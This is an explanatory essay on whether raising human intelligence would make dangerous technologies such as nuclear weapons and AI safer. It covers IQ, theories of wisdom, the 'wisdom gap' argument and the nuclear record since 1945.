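# Raising human intelligence as a way to handle dangerous technology more safely

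## What intelligence, wisdom and augmentation mean here

Human intelligence augmentation means making people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. People support it for various reasons, including better school results and faster medical research. A smaller group of philosophers, futurists and AI researchers supports it as a safety measure. They worry about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They think the gravest of these risks come from things people make, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. They argue that more intelligent people would handle these things better.

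The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, sorts dangers by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. A genocide that wipes out one people is terminal but local, and most people live through a worldwide recession. An existential catastrophe reaches everyone, and nobody recovers from it.

An article in Slate describes the worry as a mismatch between ends and means. It says humanity is gaining unprecedented power to take the physical world apart and rebuild it, but may lack the morality and foresight to use that power safely. Most people would call those qualities wisdom. The argument is therefore odd, because its advocates say that humanity lacks wisdom but propose to raise intelligence.

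Sternberg (2018) notes in *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* that IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, yet climate change, pollution and organised violence persist. This gives reason to doubt that another 30 points would help much. Whether the doubt is justified depends a good deal on what "intelligence", "wisdom" and "augmentation" mean, and people in this debate use most of these terms loosely.

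### What an IQ score measures

The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for "human intelligence amplification") describes intelligence as the ability to solve problems where progress is limited by thinking rather than by strength, stamina or money.

Psychologists measure intelligence with cognitive tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first standardised one in 1905, as *High-performing teams* recounts, but the theory came from Charles Spearman, who noticed that pupils who excelled in one school subject generally did well in the others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that this pattern has held up ever since. Someone who is good at one kind of mental test, such as defining words, is usually above average at very different kinds too, such as rotating shapes in the mind. John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century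 studies and found the pattern in every one. He also found a single common component that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. Psychologists call this component the general factor, or *g*.

The other 60% makes a result on any single test hard to interpret. Someone may recall a list of words well because of *g*, a good memory, a knack for lists, or a good day. And *g* itself is a statistical regularity, and Deary and colleagues say its cause remains a mystery.

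An IQ score describes a person's test result as a position in a population. Test publishers set the average of a reference group at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two in three people score between 85 and 115, one in 44 above 130, and about one in 740 above 145. Because the score is a position, it has no natural zero, and someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Publishers periodically re-standardise their tests to bring the average back to 100.

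The 30-point rise that Sternberg cites (the "Flynn effect", after the psychologist James Flynn) appears only when researchers score later generations against old norms. Sternberg equates this rise with the gap between an average person and a gifted one. But Deary and colleagues call its cause mysterious, and if later generations scored higher partly because they were more used to the kinds of puzzle in the tests, they gained less ability than 30 points suggests. Sternberg's argument would then be weaker, but would probably still have some force.

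Within one generation, intelligence test scores are fairly stable and help predict later outcomes. Scores at 11 and at about 80 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Scores at 11 correlate with national examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, and test scores predict job performance moderately well. A 15-point advantage in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of death and of many illnesses over the following decades. The correlation with mortality is only about 0.15 to 0.2, which corresponds to between 2 and 4% of the variation. An insurer with a million customers could use this relationship, but would learn very little from it about any one of them.

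IQ scores at the top of the scale are not sound measurements of ability. If a publisher norms a test on 2,000 people, fewer than three should score above 145, so the publisher has almost nobody against whom to calibrate higher scores. In theory, a score of 160 marks one person in about 32,000, and a score of 180 marks one in about 20 million, or a few hundred people alive today, but no publisher tests 20 million people. Tests also have too few hard questions to separate very able people from one another, so one slip or lucky guess can change a score a lot. Raising a person's IQ from 145 to 175 can still mean making their ability as rare as one person in 3.5 million, but that extends the bell curve past its data, and nobody has measured how much ability a score of 175 represents.

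### Wisdom, and a brilliant adviser

No test of wisdom is as well established as IQ tests are, and psychologists disagree about how broadly to define it. They come closest to agreeing on the kind of problem that calls for it. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) distinguishes well-structured problems, in which the solver knows every relevant quantity, from ill-structured ones, in which information is missing, goals conflict and other people want different things. Logic and expertise can settle a technical question, but they help much less in a dispute over whose interests should give way. "Wise reasoning" helps in such disputes. It combines humility about one's own knowledge, recognition of uncertainty and change, attention to other people's viewpoints, and an attempt to integrate them.

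Much of this is thinking about one's own thinking. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), a paper on whether AI systems could acquire wisdom, distinguishes the rules of thumb people apply to intractable problems from the "metacognitive" strategies they use to manage those rules, such as taking someone else's perspective or adapting to the context. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate put a similar capacity, which they call perspectival metacognition, at the centre of wise judgement.

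*Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a summary of Sternberg's theory, defines wisdom as the use of intelligence, creativity, common sense and knowledge, guided by positive ethical values, to achieve a common good. A wise person weighs her own interests against those of the people around her and those of a wider community or country, over the short and the long term. The weights need not be equal. She then adapts to her circumstances, changes them, or looks for different ones. There is no agreed definition of the common good, and a large part of wisdom is finding one and persuading others of it.

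The accounts disagree about whether wisdom requires good values. Sternberg includes them in his definition, so wisdom in his sense cannot serve evil ends, and a test of whether intelligence brings wisdom is partly a test of whether it makes people good. Grossmann and Brienza define wisdom by reasoning alone, which is easier to test, but a person who carefully considers every viewpoint and then exploits what he has learned could seemingly count as wise. *A Common Model is Essential for a Cumulative Science of Wisdom* defends the "common wisdom model", which combines perspectival metacognition with moral aspirations. For arguments about dangerous technology, a workable definition of wisdom is good judgement about ends, risks, one's own limits and other people's interests, as distinct from skill in reaching a given end.

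Suppose a brilliant adviser serves a government whose rival is building a new kind of weapon. He knows the rival's laboratories, doctrine and generals better than anyone. He calculates that a surprise attack has a nine-in-ten chance of ending the programme, so he recommends one. The government follows his advice, but the attack fails and the resulting war ruins both countries.

The adviser's intelligence and knowledge did not fail. His moral character may also have been sound; he may have been honest, loyal and sick at the thought of casualties. His rationality is harder to judge. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, who distinguishes rationality from IQ, defines it as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. He divides the mind into three parts. The first runs automatic responses, the second supplies the computing power that IQ tests mostly measure, and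 the third, the "reflective mind", governs goals and determines when a person stops to think again. *Intelligence and Moral Development* discusses wisdom under this third part. If the adviser never looked for evidence against his nine-in-ten estimate, he was irrational in Stanovich's sense, whatever his IQ. *Critical Thinking* cites experiments in which people of high cognitive ability preferred one-sided arguments as often as everyone else did.

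But if the estimate was sound and the government had told him only to find the surest way to end the programme, his advice was a rational means to that end. He still never asked whether the end was worth a one-in-ten chance of ruin, or what the millions of people who would bear the risk might think of it. He also may not have asked whether anybody could know such a figure, and *The Intelligent Attitude* counts awareness of what is currently unknowable as a mark of wisdom. Sternberg lists false omniscience and false invulnerability among the ways leaders are foolish, and the adviser shows both.

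With 30 more IQ points, he might have seen the flaw, but he might also have written a more persuasive case for the same attack. Sternberg and Glück hold in *Wisdom* that wise people are smart but don't necessarily have the highest IQs, and Grossmann and Brienza report only weak positive correlations between wise reasoning and scores on intelligence tests.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* starts with a broad definition of intelligence that includes wisdom, good judgement, empathy and philosophical ability, but not kindness or conscientiousness. It then settles on IQ, on the grounds that IQ is fairly easy to measure and that traits which are hard to measure are hard to increase. The essay concedes that raising only the measurable traits could be distorting. A method that raises IQ does not necessarily raise the other traits in the broad definition, so readers who keep that definition in mind will overestimate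 what the argument shows. Wise reasoning also looks difficult to raise. Grossmann and Brienza find that it varies within one person over several days at least as much as it varies between people, whereas differences in IQ persist for most of a lifetime.

### Collective IQ

The adviser did not act alone. A cabinet that made him defend his figure to a sceptic might have stopped the attack without any change in anyone's IQ, so the phrase "collective IQ" is ambiguous.

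The intelligence of a group can mean the distribution of IQ among its members, especially the average. The average matters partly because shifting it changes how many people are at the extremes. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the share of people above 145 on the old scale would nearly triple. The intelligence of a group can also mean how well its members perform when they work together. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, used "collective IQ" in this second sense, for an organisation's ability to pool what its members know and apply it to a hard problem.

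Most researchers now call the group's capacity collective intelligence, and it is clearer to keep "collective IQ" for populations. Some look for a factor *c* in the scores of groups, by analogy with Spearman's *g*. *g versus c* compares the two factors using two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) and checks, among other things, whether scores on different tasks all correlate positively. Evidence about a population's IQ does not carry over to the collective intelligence of groups, or the reverse. For example, a country could raise its average IQ without improving how its cabinet works together.

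### Augmentation, weak and strong

Augmentation covers any method that makes living people more intelligent, or future people more intelligent than they would have been. Some authors call it "amplification" or "cognitive enhancement". The definition includes many familiar practices. Slate classes caffeine, meditation and education as conventional enhancement, and reserves "radical" for methods, many still in research, that would change cognition far more.

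*HIA and X-risk part 2* distinguishes strong from weak augmentation by the size of the gain. Strong augmentation means a gain of something like 30 or 50 IQ points, which the essay describes as going from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. "Genius" is generous for a gain of 30 points, which would take an average person to 130, a level that one person in 44 already reaches. A gain of 50 points would take the same person to 150, a level reached by about one in 2,300. Weak augmentation is any smaller gain, and it would have to work mainly by giving millions of people a slight increase.

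The essay also assumes that augmentation would be open to anyone who wants it, so advocates cannot answer the worry about the brilliant adviser by promising to augment only good people. It describes selective access as largely unworkable and ethically fraught, and treats open access as the stricter test of whether augmentation makes the world safer.

### A short history of the idea

Engelbart set out the programme in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He argued that the complexity and urgency of human problems were growing faster than people's ability to cope with them, which is already close to the modern argument. But he wanted to improve the whole system of language, methods, training and machines with which people think, without changing anyone's brain. In the 2000s Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg turned to the ethics and regulation of enhancing cognition itself.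 Sandberg did part of this work within an EU project, ENHANCE, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* page. Bostrom also tied enhancement to survival, and Slate quotes him on its "wide range of risk-reducing potential".

The link reached a wider public in 2009. Cascio (2009), in *The Nöoscene*, an article for *The Atlantic*, pointed out that people had augmented their thinking for millennia, early on through written language. His hopeful scenario, quoted in io9's *Google Is Making Us Smarter*, was that humanity would survive the coming decades "by getting smarter". In an online exchange the same year, Sandberg argued that much of the benefit of enhancement would go to society at large through better governance, cooperation and ideas, and a blogger writing as Roko argued that it would reduce existential risk. Readers raised two objections that have persisted. One was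 that clever people might only defend their cherished false beliefs more skilfully. The other was that if fairly intelligent, well-meaning people cause the worst accidents, having more of them could make the world more dangerous. Verdoux (2010), in *Risk Mysterianism and Cognitive Boosters*, made the favourable case in academic form, arguing that enhancement could make people better at analysing and controlling existential risks.

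The proposal returned between 2023 and 2026 with a narrower purpose. Cascio and Verdoux had wanted greater intelligence to deal with dangers in general. *HIA and X-risk part 2* focuses on the danger that artificial general intelligence will be built before anyone has solved alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. It assumes that building such a system without solving alignment would kill everyone, and that alignment is extremely hard to solve. Both assumptions are contested. The essay's companion piece gives the reasons to think greater human intelligence would lower the risk, and the essay collects every reason its author could find to think it would raise the risk.

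## The claim that wisdom is what humanity lacks

Most arguments for augmentation as a safety measure start from an older complaint, which the astronomer Carl Sagan put in its best-known form: humanity has become powerful more quickly than it has become wise. People who make the complaint usually reason like this:

1. Technology keeps increasing people's power to destroy.
2. People's wisdom in using that power grows more slowly, if it grows at all.
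3. Trial and error cannot correct some of the resulting mistakes, because the first one would also be the last.
4. So humanity must close the gap between its power and its wisdom before it makes such a mistake.

The conclusion leaves open how to close the gap. Governments could slow dangerous technologies or change the order in which they arrive, as Bostrom has proposed. Raising intelligence is another option, but the case for it needs a fifth premise, that more intelligent people would be wiser or at least better at the tasks that call for wisdom. Martin Hellman, Max Tegmark, E. O. Wilson and Toby Ord have each put forward a well-known version of the argument without this premise, and they disagree about what humanity lacks.

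### What is supposed to be lagging

In Stanford Magazine's *Wisdom Gap* (2012), the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Hellman compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old boy with a new driving licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari, who will either grow up quickly or kill himself. Hellman argues that "social progress" lags behind technology. He hoped that a society that saw how unacceptable its nuclear risk was would ask how it had got there and what other catastrophes it was neglecting. He also hoped that people working on global warming, bioterrorism and nuclear war would then stop competing for resources. Some years later he used the Ferrari comparison again in Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*, this time to discuss ethical progress. His first evidence that people can speed up ethical progress was that he and his wife had rescued their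 marriage.

In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, the physicist Tegmark (2016) describes a race between the growing power of technology and people's ability to manage it. Technology accelerates because engineers use each generation of it to build the next. People used to gain wisdom from mistakes, developing fire extinguishers after house fires and seat belts after car crashes. Since these are feats of engineering, "wisdom" in Tegmark's sense includes a good deal of technical skill, and he counts research on keeping AI systems beneficial as a gain in wisdom. His version of the claim is the easiest to combine with a case for augmentation, because cleverer engineers would probably build better safety devices. It is much less obvious that greater intelligence would improve people's judgment in personal matters such as marriage.

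The biologist Edward O. Wilson described the problem without mentioning wisdom. In a 2009 public conversation, reported in Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, he said that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. If our emotions date from the Stone Age, they won't change soon enough to help, which leaves institutions and self-knowledge. Wilson stressed self-knowledge. He wanted rational answers about where people come from and what they are, and he told Lundborg, in *Wilson says selfish people, altruistic groups win*, that science would supply them better than religion or philosophy. Asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, he said yes, "if we are honest and smart", and raising intelligence would help only with the second condition.

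The philosopher Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, comes closest to the numbered argument. He writes that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from. In a talk from the same year, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, he treats prudence and patience as virtues that a whole civilisation can have or lack. If the roughly one million years that a typical species lasts were a single human life, he reckons, a four-year election cycle would last about four hours, and a visionary politician would think half a day ahead.

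Ord also differs from the others about where wisdom would come from. He told Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that only new institutions could give humanity as a whole the wisdom, prudence and patience it needs. On that view, a society could become much wiser without its members changing.

Hellman and Ord both describe humanity as an adolescent, and I think the comparison is a little too comforting.

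Most teenagers become more careful even if nobody plans it, and they have parents who went through the same thing. There is no known process that makes a species more careful in this way.

### Risk per century

Power and wisdom have no common unit, so nobody can measure the gap between them, but Ord's risk estimates allow a more exact version of the argument. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1% for the last century and about one in six for this one. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity's chance of surviving four centuries would be a little under a half, and its chance of surviving ten would be about 16%.

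Natural dangers must be far smaller. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and natural plagues had carried even a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion.

This version doesn't need premise 2, because even if wisdom grew just fast enough to hold the risk at one in six, humanity would still almost certainly destroy itself within a few thousand years. It requires only that the risk is high now and will not fall by itself, which is easier to defend than a claim about two growth rates. But one in six is Ord's judgement, and he says that nobody can state these risks precisely.

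The reason is Premise 3. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might need a thousand trials to measure a 1% chance accurately, and we don't have a thousand Earths to run them on. Political change is also harder, because people usually find the will to change a system after they have seen it fail. Intelligence matters here because people have to work out the answer in advance when they cannot learn it from experience.

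Premise 3 is easy to overstate. Nobody can learn from a final catastrophe, but people can learn a great deal from near misses and small accidents. Airlines have become very safe partly by studying both. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safety lay in day-to-day judgement and a long sequence of small, correct decisions. That is close to trial and error on a small scale. He wrote that the human qualities required were patience, flexibility and intelligence.

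Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, also gives premise 1 a more worrying form. Hellman's examples are mostly about what governments can do. Nielsen asks whether science will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. If one appeared, the average level of wisdom would hardly matter. Even if only one person in a hundred million wanted to use it, that would be about eighty people, and a wiser majority would help only if it could find and stop all of them.

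### The record since 1945

The decades since Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide a good deal of evidence against Ord's claim that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have such weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Most countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By Hellman's own figures, given in Scientific American, the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 14,000 when he wrote, during Donald Trump's first presidency. He also lists the abolition of slavery, universal suffrage and better human rights as changes that once seemed impossible.

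The Montreal Protocol is perhaps the best example. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and production of these gases has almost stopped.

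On the other side, Tegmark counts more than a dozen occasions on which the world came close to accidental nuclear war. Ord describes one of them in detail. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped low-explosive depth charges as warning shots to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It had no radio contact, its ventilation had failed, and carbon dioxide had built up until some of the crew fainted. Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed.

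On the flotilla's other three submarines, those two officers could have fired on their own authority. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, so Savitsky needed his consent too. Arkhipov refused and persuaded the captain to surface.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. The arms race also continued after the Cold War. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China has been enlarging its arsenal.

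Hellman asked hundreds of people how long, to the nearest power of ten, nuclear deterrence would last before it failed and destroyed civilisation. Almost everyone thought ten years too short and a thousand too long, so he took a hundred years, or a risk of roughly 1% a year. This is a crude survey of opinion, since an answer that rounds to a hundred could mean anything from about 32 to 316 years, or an annual risk of roughly 3% down to 0.3%. But the 81 years since 1945 without nuclear war are consistent with his estimate. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through them without such a war is about 44%. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out only risks above about 3.6% a year.

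Even that may be too generous to the record, because a civilisation that had destroyed itself would have nobody left to count the years.

People have built treaties, inspections and hotlines that did not exist in 1945, so the record does not support the flat claim that wisdom has failed to grow. It also does not show that they have built enough of them. Nielsen is more optimistic. He thinks humanity has so far dealt surprisingly well with the problems its technology creates, and he would probably leave the worry to future generations if artificial superintelligence were not on the horizon. He is troubled that superintelligence could make the problems arrive faster.

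### Luck, judgement and circular definitions

The B-59 incident can be read as a case of either wisdom or folly. Ord calls Arkhipov's presence the purest luck, but one could equally say that the episode shows good judgement in a dreadful situation and a useful rule about consent. If Arkhipov had been on another submarine and the torpedo had gone off, people would now cite the same navy, with the same rules, as proof that humanity was not wise enough for nuclear weapons.

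Circularity is a problem for the wisdom-gap argument. If someone infers from arms races and near misses that humanity lacks wisdom, then citing that lack of wisdom to explain them adds nothing. Wisdom can explain how well people handle dangerous technology only if there is a way to tell how wise they are before anyone knows the outcome.

Ord says in his interview that a more mature humanity would devote as much time and talent to governing new technologies as it does to developing them. This suggests one possible measure of wisdom, because a researcher could count the people and money on each side without knowing whether a disaster followed. Another is the delay between a credible warning and an adequate response, which was about thirteen years for the ozone layer. Researchers could then check whether societies that did well on such measures later had fewer dangerous accidents. None of the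 four versions includes such a test, so premise 2 is, for now, more an impression than a finding, though it may well be correct.

Another apparent difficulty is that the same governments, with much the same people in them, moved quickly on ozone depletion and slowly on climate change. Their wisdom is unlikely to have changed much between the two negotiations. Cost and incentives explain the contrast better than a general shortage of wisdom does. A handful of companies made most of the ozone-destroying gases, and substitutes were fairly cheap, whereas almost the entire world economy ran on fossil fuels.

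### What a bottleneck is

People who say that wisdom, or intelligence, is what humanity lacks are claiming that it is a bottleneck, the factor whose shortage limits the result. Adding more of the other factors achieves little, and in the strict case only a small increase in the bottleneck improves the result, while a small increase in any other factor has no effect.

Suppose safety depends on intelligence (*I*), good will (*G*) and coordination (*C*). The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale. IQ has no natural zero, so "20% more intelligence" does not mean going from an IQ of 100 to 120.

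In the strict model, safety equals the lowest of the three:

*S* = min(*I*, *G*, *C*)

If intelligence is 0.6, good will is 0.4 and coordination is 0.7, then safety is 0.4, the lowest of the three. Raising intelligence by 20%, to 0.72, leaves safety at 0.4, but raising good will by 20%, to 0.48, also raises safety by 20%. If good will passed 0.6, intelligence would become the bottleneck, and further gains in good will would not increase safety.

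In the other model, safety is a weighted product:

*S* = *I*^0.3 × *G*^0.4 × *C*^0.3

Here, raising any factor always increases safety. The same 20% increase in intelligence multiplies safety by 1.2^0.3, a gain of about 5.6% whatever the starting levels. More intelligence can also make up for a loss in another factor, but the percentage increase has to be larger than the loss. If good will fell by 20%, intelligence would have to rise by about 35% to keep safety where it was.

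Some real situations are more like the first model. The crew of B-59 needed somebody who would refuse, and a cleverer political officer who still said yes would have changed nothing. Vaccine design is more like the second, since a team can partly make up for a small budget with good ideas. People who argue about augmentation seldom say which model they have in mind, though much of their disagreement is about which one applies.

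### Other shortages

In the 2009 online exchange about enhancement and existential risk, a commenter writing as Psychohistorian argued that the problem was people not caring enough. That would make good will the lowest factor. Ord's career lends the point some support. Although he was intelligent and already a professional ethicist who gave away a large part of his income, he was slow to turn to the long-term future because present suffering felt much more visceral. The people with most at stake in the future cannot remind anyone to care, since they have no vote and mostly do not exist yet.

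A participant in the same exchange quoted the economist Robin Hanson in support of a different diagnosis, that people do not want to understand. If that is right, raising people's intelligence may simply make them better at avoiding understanding.

The fullest reply is in *HIA and X-risk part 1* by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence augmentation and writes under the pseudonym tsvibt. He accepts that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks self-deception weakens as a danger becomes more concrete. Almost nobody jumps off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Understanding can also make an invisible danger concrete. If a nurse is about to put a needle in your arm that has just been in an HIV-positive patient, you will pull away at once, even though you have never seen a virus.

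The needle is a good example, but it works partly because the danger is to yourself. Someone who knows how viruses spread may not be as afraid for a stranger's great-grandchildren. The reply is therefore stronger for dangers that threaten the people who create them, as tsvibt believes advanced AI does, than for dangers that threaten only others.

Tegmark blames incentives, and credits the point to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Individually sensible choices can lead to a result that everyone dislikes. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds it, that country gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both build it, each gets 2. Whatever the other country does, a country gets one more point by building. So both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had built.

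Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The bad result doesn't come from stupidity, and more intelligent governments might only reach it sooner. They need different incentives. If an inspectorate could impose a penalty of more than one point on any country that built the weapon, holding back would become the better choice whatever the other country did. Tegmark says that peer pressure, laws and economic systems change incentives in this way within societies. No authority reliably does so between great powers. Experiments can test whether more intelligent players cooperate better when they meet repeatedly.

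The remaining possible cause is weak institutions, which both Wilson and Ord name. Ord's interview includes proposals such as official representatives for future generations, or seats set aside for them in the US Senate or the House of Lords. He admits that it isn't yet clear which changes would help most. He also warns that institutions that must never fail may become so protective that they damage humanity's prospects in another way.

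These diagnoses overlap, and Tegmark describes the ability to escape bad equilibria as a form of wisdom. But they lead to different advice. If people care too little, one might try moral education or moral enhancement. If the incentives are bad, an inspectorate with real powers would help more than kinder citizens.

### "That needs brainpower too"

tsvibt's answer to all of these diagnoses is that nobody knows how to fix the problems they identify because nobody has had the right ideas, and ideas take brainpower. He grants that critics may be partly right that the world needs better values, judgement and wisdom more than it needs IQ. But he argues that judgement is difficult mental work, that values depend on understanding, and that moving public debate towards better values is another hard problem. He adds that somebody would have to work out how to make strong social disapproval of dangerous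 research last for a century.

If this answer is right, intelligence also helps to produce the other factors in safety. Suppose that 20% more intelligence led people to find ways of raising good will and coordination by 5% each. Safety would then rise by 5% instead of not at all in the strict model, and by about 9.3% instead of 5.6% in the weighted model. So augmentation could improve safety even if good will were the bottleneck, provided this side effect is real and large enough.

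As it stands, though, the answer is unfalsifiable, because any failure can be blamed on too little intelligence. If a society had bad institutions, it needed more intelligence to design good ones. If it had good designs and ignored them, it needed more intelligence to persuade people. If people were persuaded and did nothing, that was another hard problem for more intelligence to solve.

People who favour other explanations could make the same argument. Augmentation requires funding, regulation, public trust and a fair way of sharing it out, so someone who thinks institutions are the bottleneck can reply that raising intelligence is fundamentally an institutional problem. Someone who blames a lack of good will can say that clever people will not work on safety unless they care about it. Each factor probably does help to produce the others, but that alone does not show where to start.

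Climate policy is an awkward case for the claim that humanity lacks ideas. Ord says that people today already have a very good idea of what future generations would want, namely much more action than governments are taking. He thinks the world lacks a mechanism that would make governments take future generations' interests into account. But he had just described several possible mechanisms, which makes it harder to call this a lack of ideas.

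In the same essay, tsvibt says he sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who claim that augmentation would raise existential risk. If they really believed that society uses cleverness for bad ends, he argues, they should be spending all their time finding out why. This argument is weak, because a person can be right about a problem without devoting her life to it, and people such as Hellman and Ord have spent years on values and institutions.

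The thesis becomes testable once its supporters say how large the side effect should be and how soon it should appear. They could predict that a country whose people became much better at reasoning would handle its weapons, epidemics and rivals noticeably better within a generation or two. Sternberg points out that the great collective problems outlasted the twentieth century's rise in IQ scores, which is a crude test that counts against the thesis. The spread of universal suffrage and the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals in the same century count in its favour. Neither observation separates the effect of intelligence from the effects of wealth, schooling and the experience of two world wars.

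## Why more intelligence might make humanity safer

tsvibt's case for augmentation starts from a general view about power. When people become better able to understand and change the world, he argues, they mostly use the ability to look after themselves, their families and their societies. He grants exceptions. People sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, and cleverer people could sell more of both. So the general view needs more specific arguments behind it, and he published several in November 2025, alongside a brief appeal to the reversal test, which asks opponents why the present level of intelligence would be the best one. Bostrom and Sandberg had made others more than fifteen years earlier.

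### Good outcomes are narrow targets

Most ways of rearranging a thing make it worse. tsvibt gives the example of an aspiring surgeon. Anyone can cut a patient, but helping one requires knowing where and how to cut, what to do next, and how to care for the patient afterwards. Similarly, piling up nuclear material that melts down is much easier than building a pile that heats up without melting and drawing useful energy from it. Since good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones, he concludes that greater intelligence increases people's ability to do good on a large scale more than their ability to do harm.

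That doesn't quite follow. The surgeon example shows that helping takes more knowledge than hurting, but the effect of additional intelligence depends on where a society starts. Suppose that, on an invented scale, causing some disaster takes a level of understanding of 5 and preventing it takes 8. A society at level 6 can already cause the disaster, so any further gain only brings it closer to prevention, and tsvibt is right. But a society at level 4 can do neither. If it rises to 6, it can cause the disaster but not prevent it, and it has to reach 8 before anybody causes the disaster.

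Nuclear weapons fit the first case, because people have known how to build them since 1945. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" fits the second, because nobody knows of one yet. An AI system that could kill everyone also fits the second, if tsvibt is right that such a system is possible. The argument is therefore weaker for new dangers, which worry its advocates most, than for old ones.

Attack is also often easier than defence when both sides know the same things. If a defender has twenty weak points and blocks 99% of attacks on each, an attacker who tries all twenty still has about an 18% chance of getting through. But defenders sometimes win completely, as they did against smallpox. The disease spread without anyone understanding it, and stopping it took vaccines and a worldwide campaign. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and it has not come back.

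### Problems that allow one attempt

People cannot learn from a final catastrophe, and tsvibt adds that this hinders careful people more than reckless ones. Someone who only wants to build a very powerful AI system can learn from failed attempts, which kill nobody, and try again, but someone who wants the first such system to be safe may get only one attempt. For such problems, he writes, "You can't let reality do your thinking for you", so people need theory and foresight, which take brainpower.

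This argument assumes that people can predict dangers by reasoning instead of discovering them by trial. The history of nuclear weapons includes a case where such a prediction succeeded and one where it failed. In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

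The designers were already exceptionally able, and another 30 IQ points might not have helped them as much as a better measurement of lithium. When a problem allows only one attempt, greater intelligence helps most if the relevant facts are already available and somebody has to put them together. It may also help people invent small, safe experiments, which give them several attempts instead of one.

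tsvibt counts good government as a problem with one or very few attempts, on the grounds that there is only one US government and it changes slowly. This seems too strong. Americans replaced their first constitution within a decade, and countries can copy what works elsewhere.

Slate extends the argument for foresight by suggesting that we may be unable to recognise some dangers, and so unable to prepare for them, without concepts that no unenhanced human mind can grasp. This is possible, but nobody can estimate how many such dangers exist, and a concept that reveals a danger might also show someone how to cause it.

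### Foresight and mistakes

In the 2009 online exchange, Sandberg made the more modest suggestion that smarter people tend to be more far-sighted and cooperative, which would make them more careful about distant risks. But he allowed that fearfulness, or how heavily people discount the future, might matter more than intelligence.

How much people discount future harm could easily matter more than how well they analyze it. Someone who discounts it by 5% a year gives a disaster fifty years away about 9% of the weight of the same disaster today. At 3% a year, the weight is about 23%, or 2.6 times as much. To have the same effect without changing the discount rate, an analyst would have to find that the disaster was 2.6 times as bad as people thought.

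Intelligence probably helps people work out consequences more than it helps them care about them. tsvibt describes someone who has played with exponential growth since the age of eight, sees the first thousand cases of a pandemic, and immediately knows how frightened to be and how soon. If cases double every three days, 1,000 become about a million in a month. Many people can follow that calculation and still feel no urgency on the first day. But one alarmed person can't stop an epidemic, so the benefit also depends on whether more intelligent people cooperate better, which is a question for experiments.

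Slate argues that a smarter population would make fewer catastrophic mistakes, and cites the link between IQ and health as indirect evidence. A study it quotes attributes this link to the fact that diseases and accidents "do damage largely because of cognitive error", since people have to guard against harm that does not exist yet. If so, a cognitively enhanced population should be less likely to destroy itself by accident, especially as the world becomes more complex.

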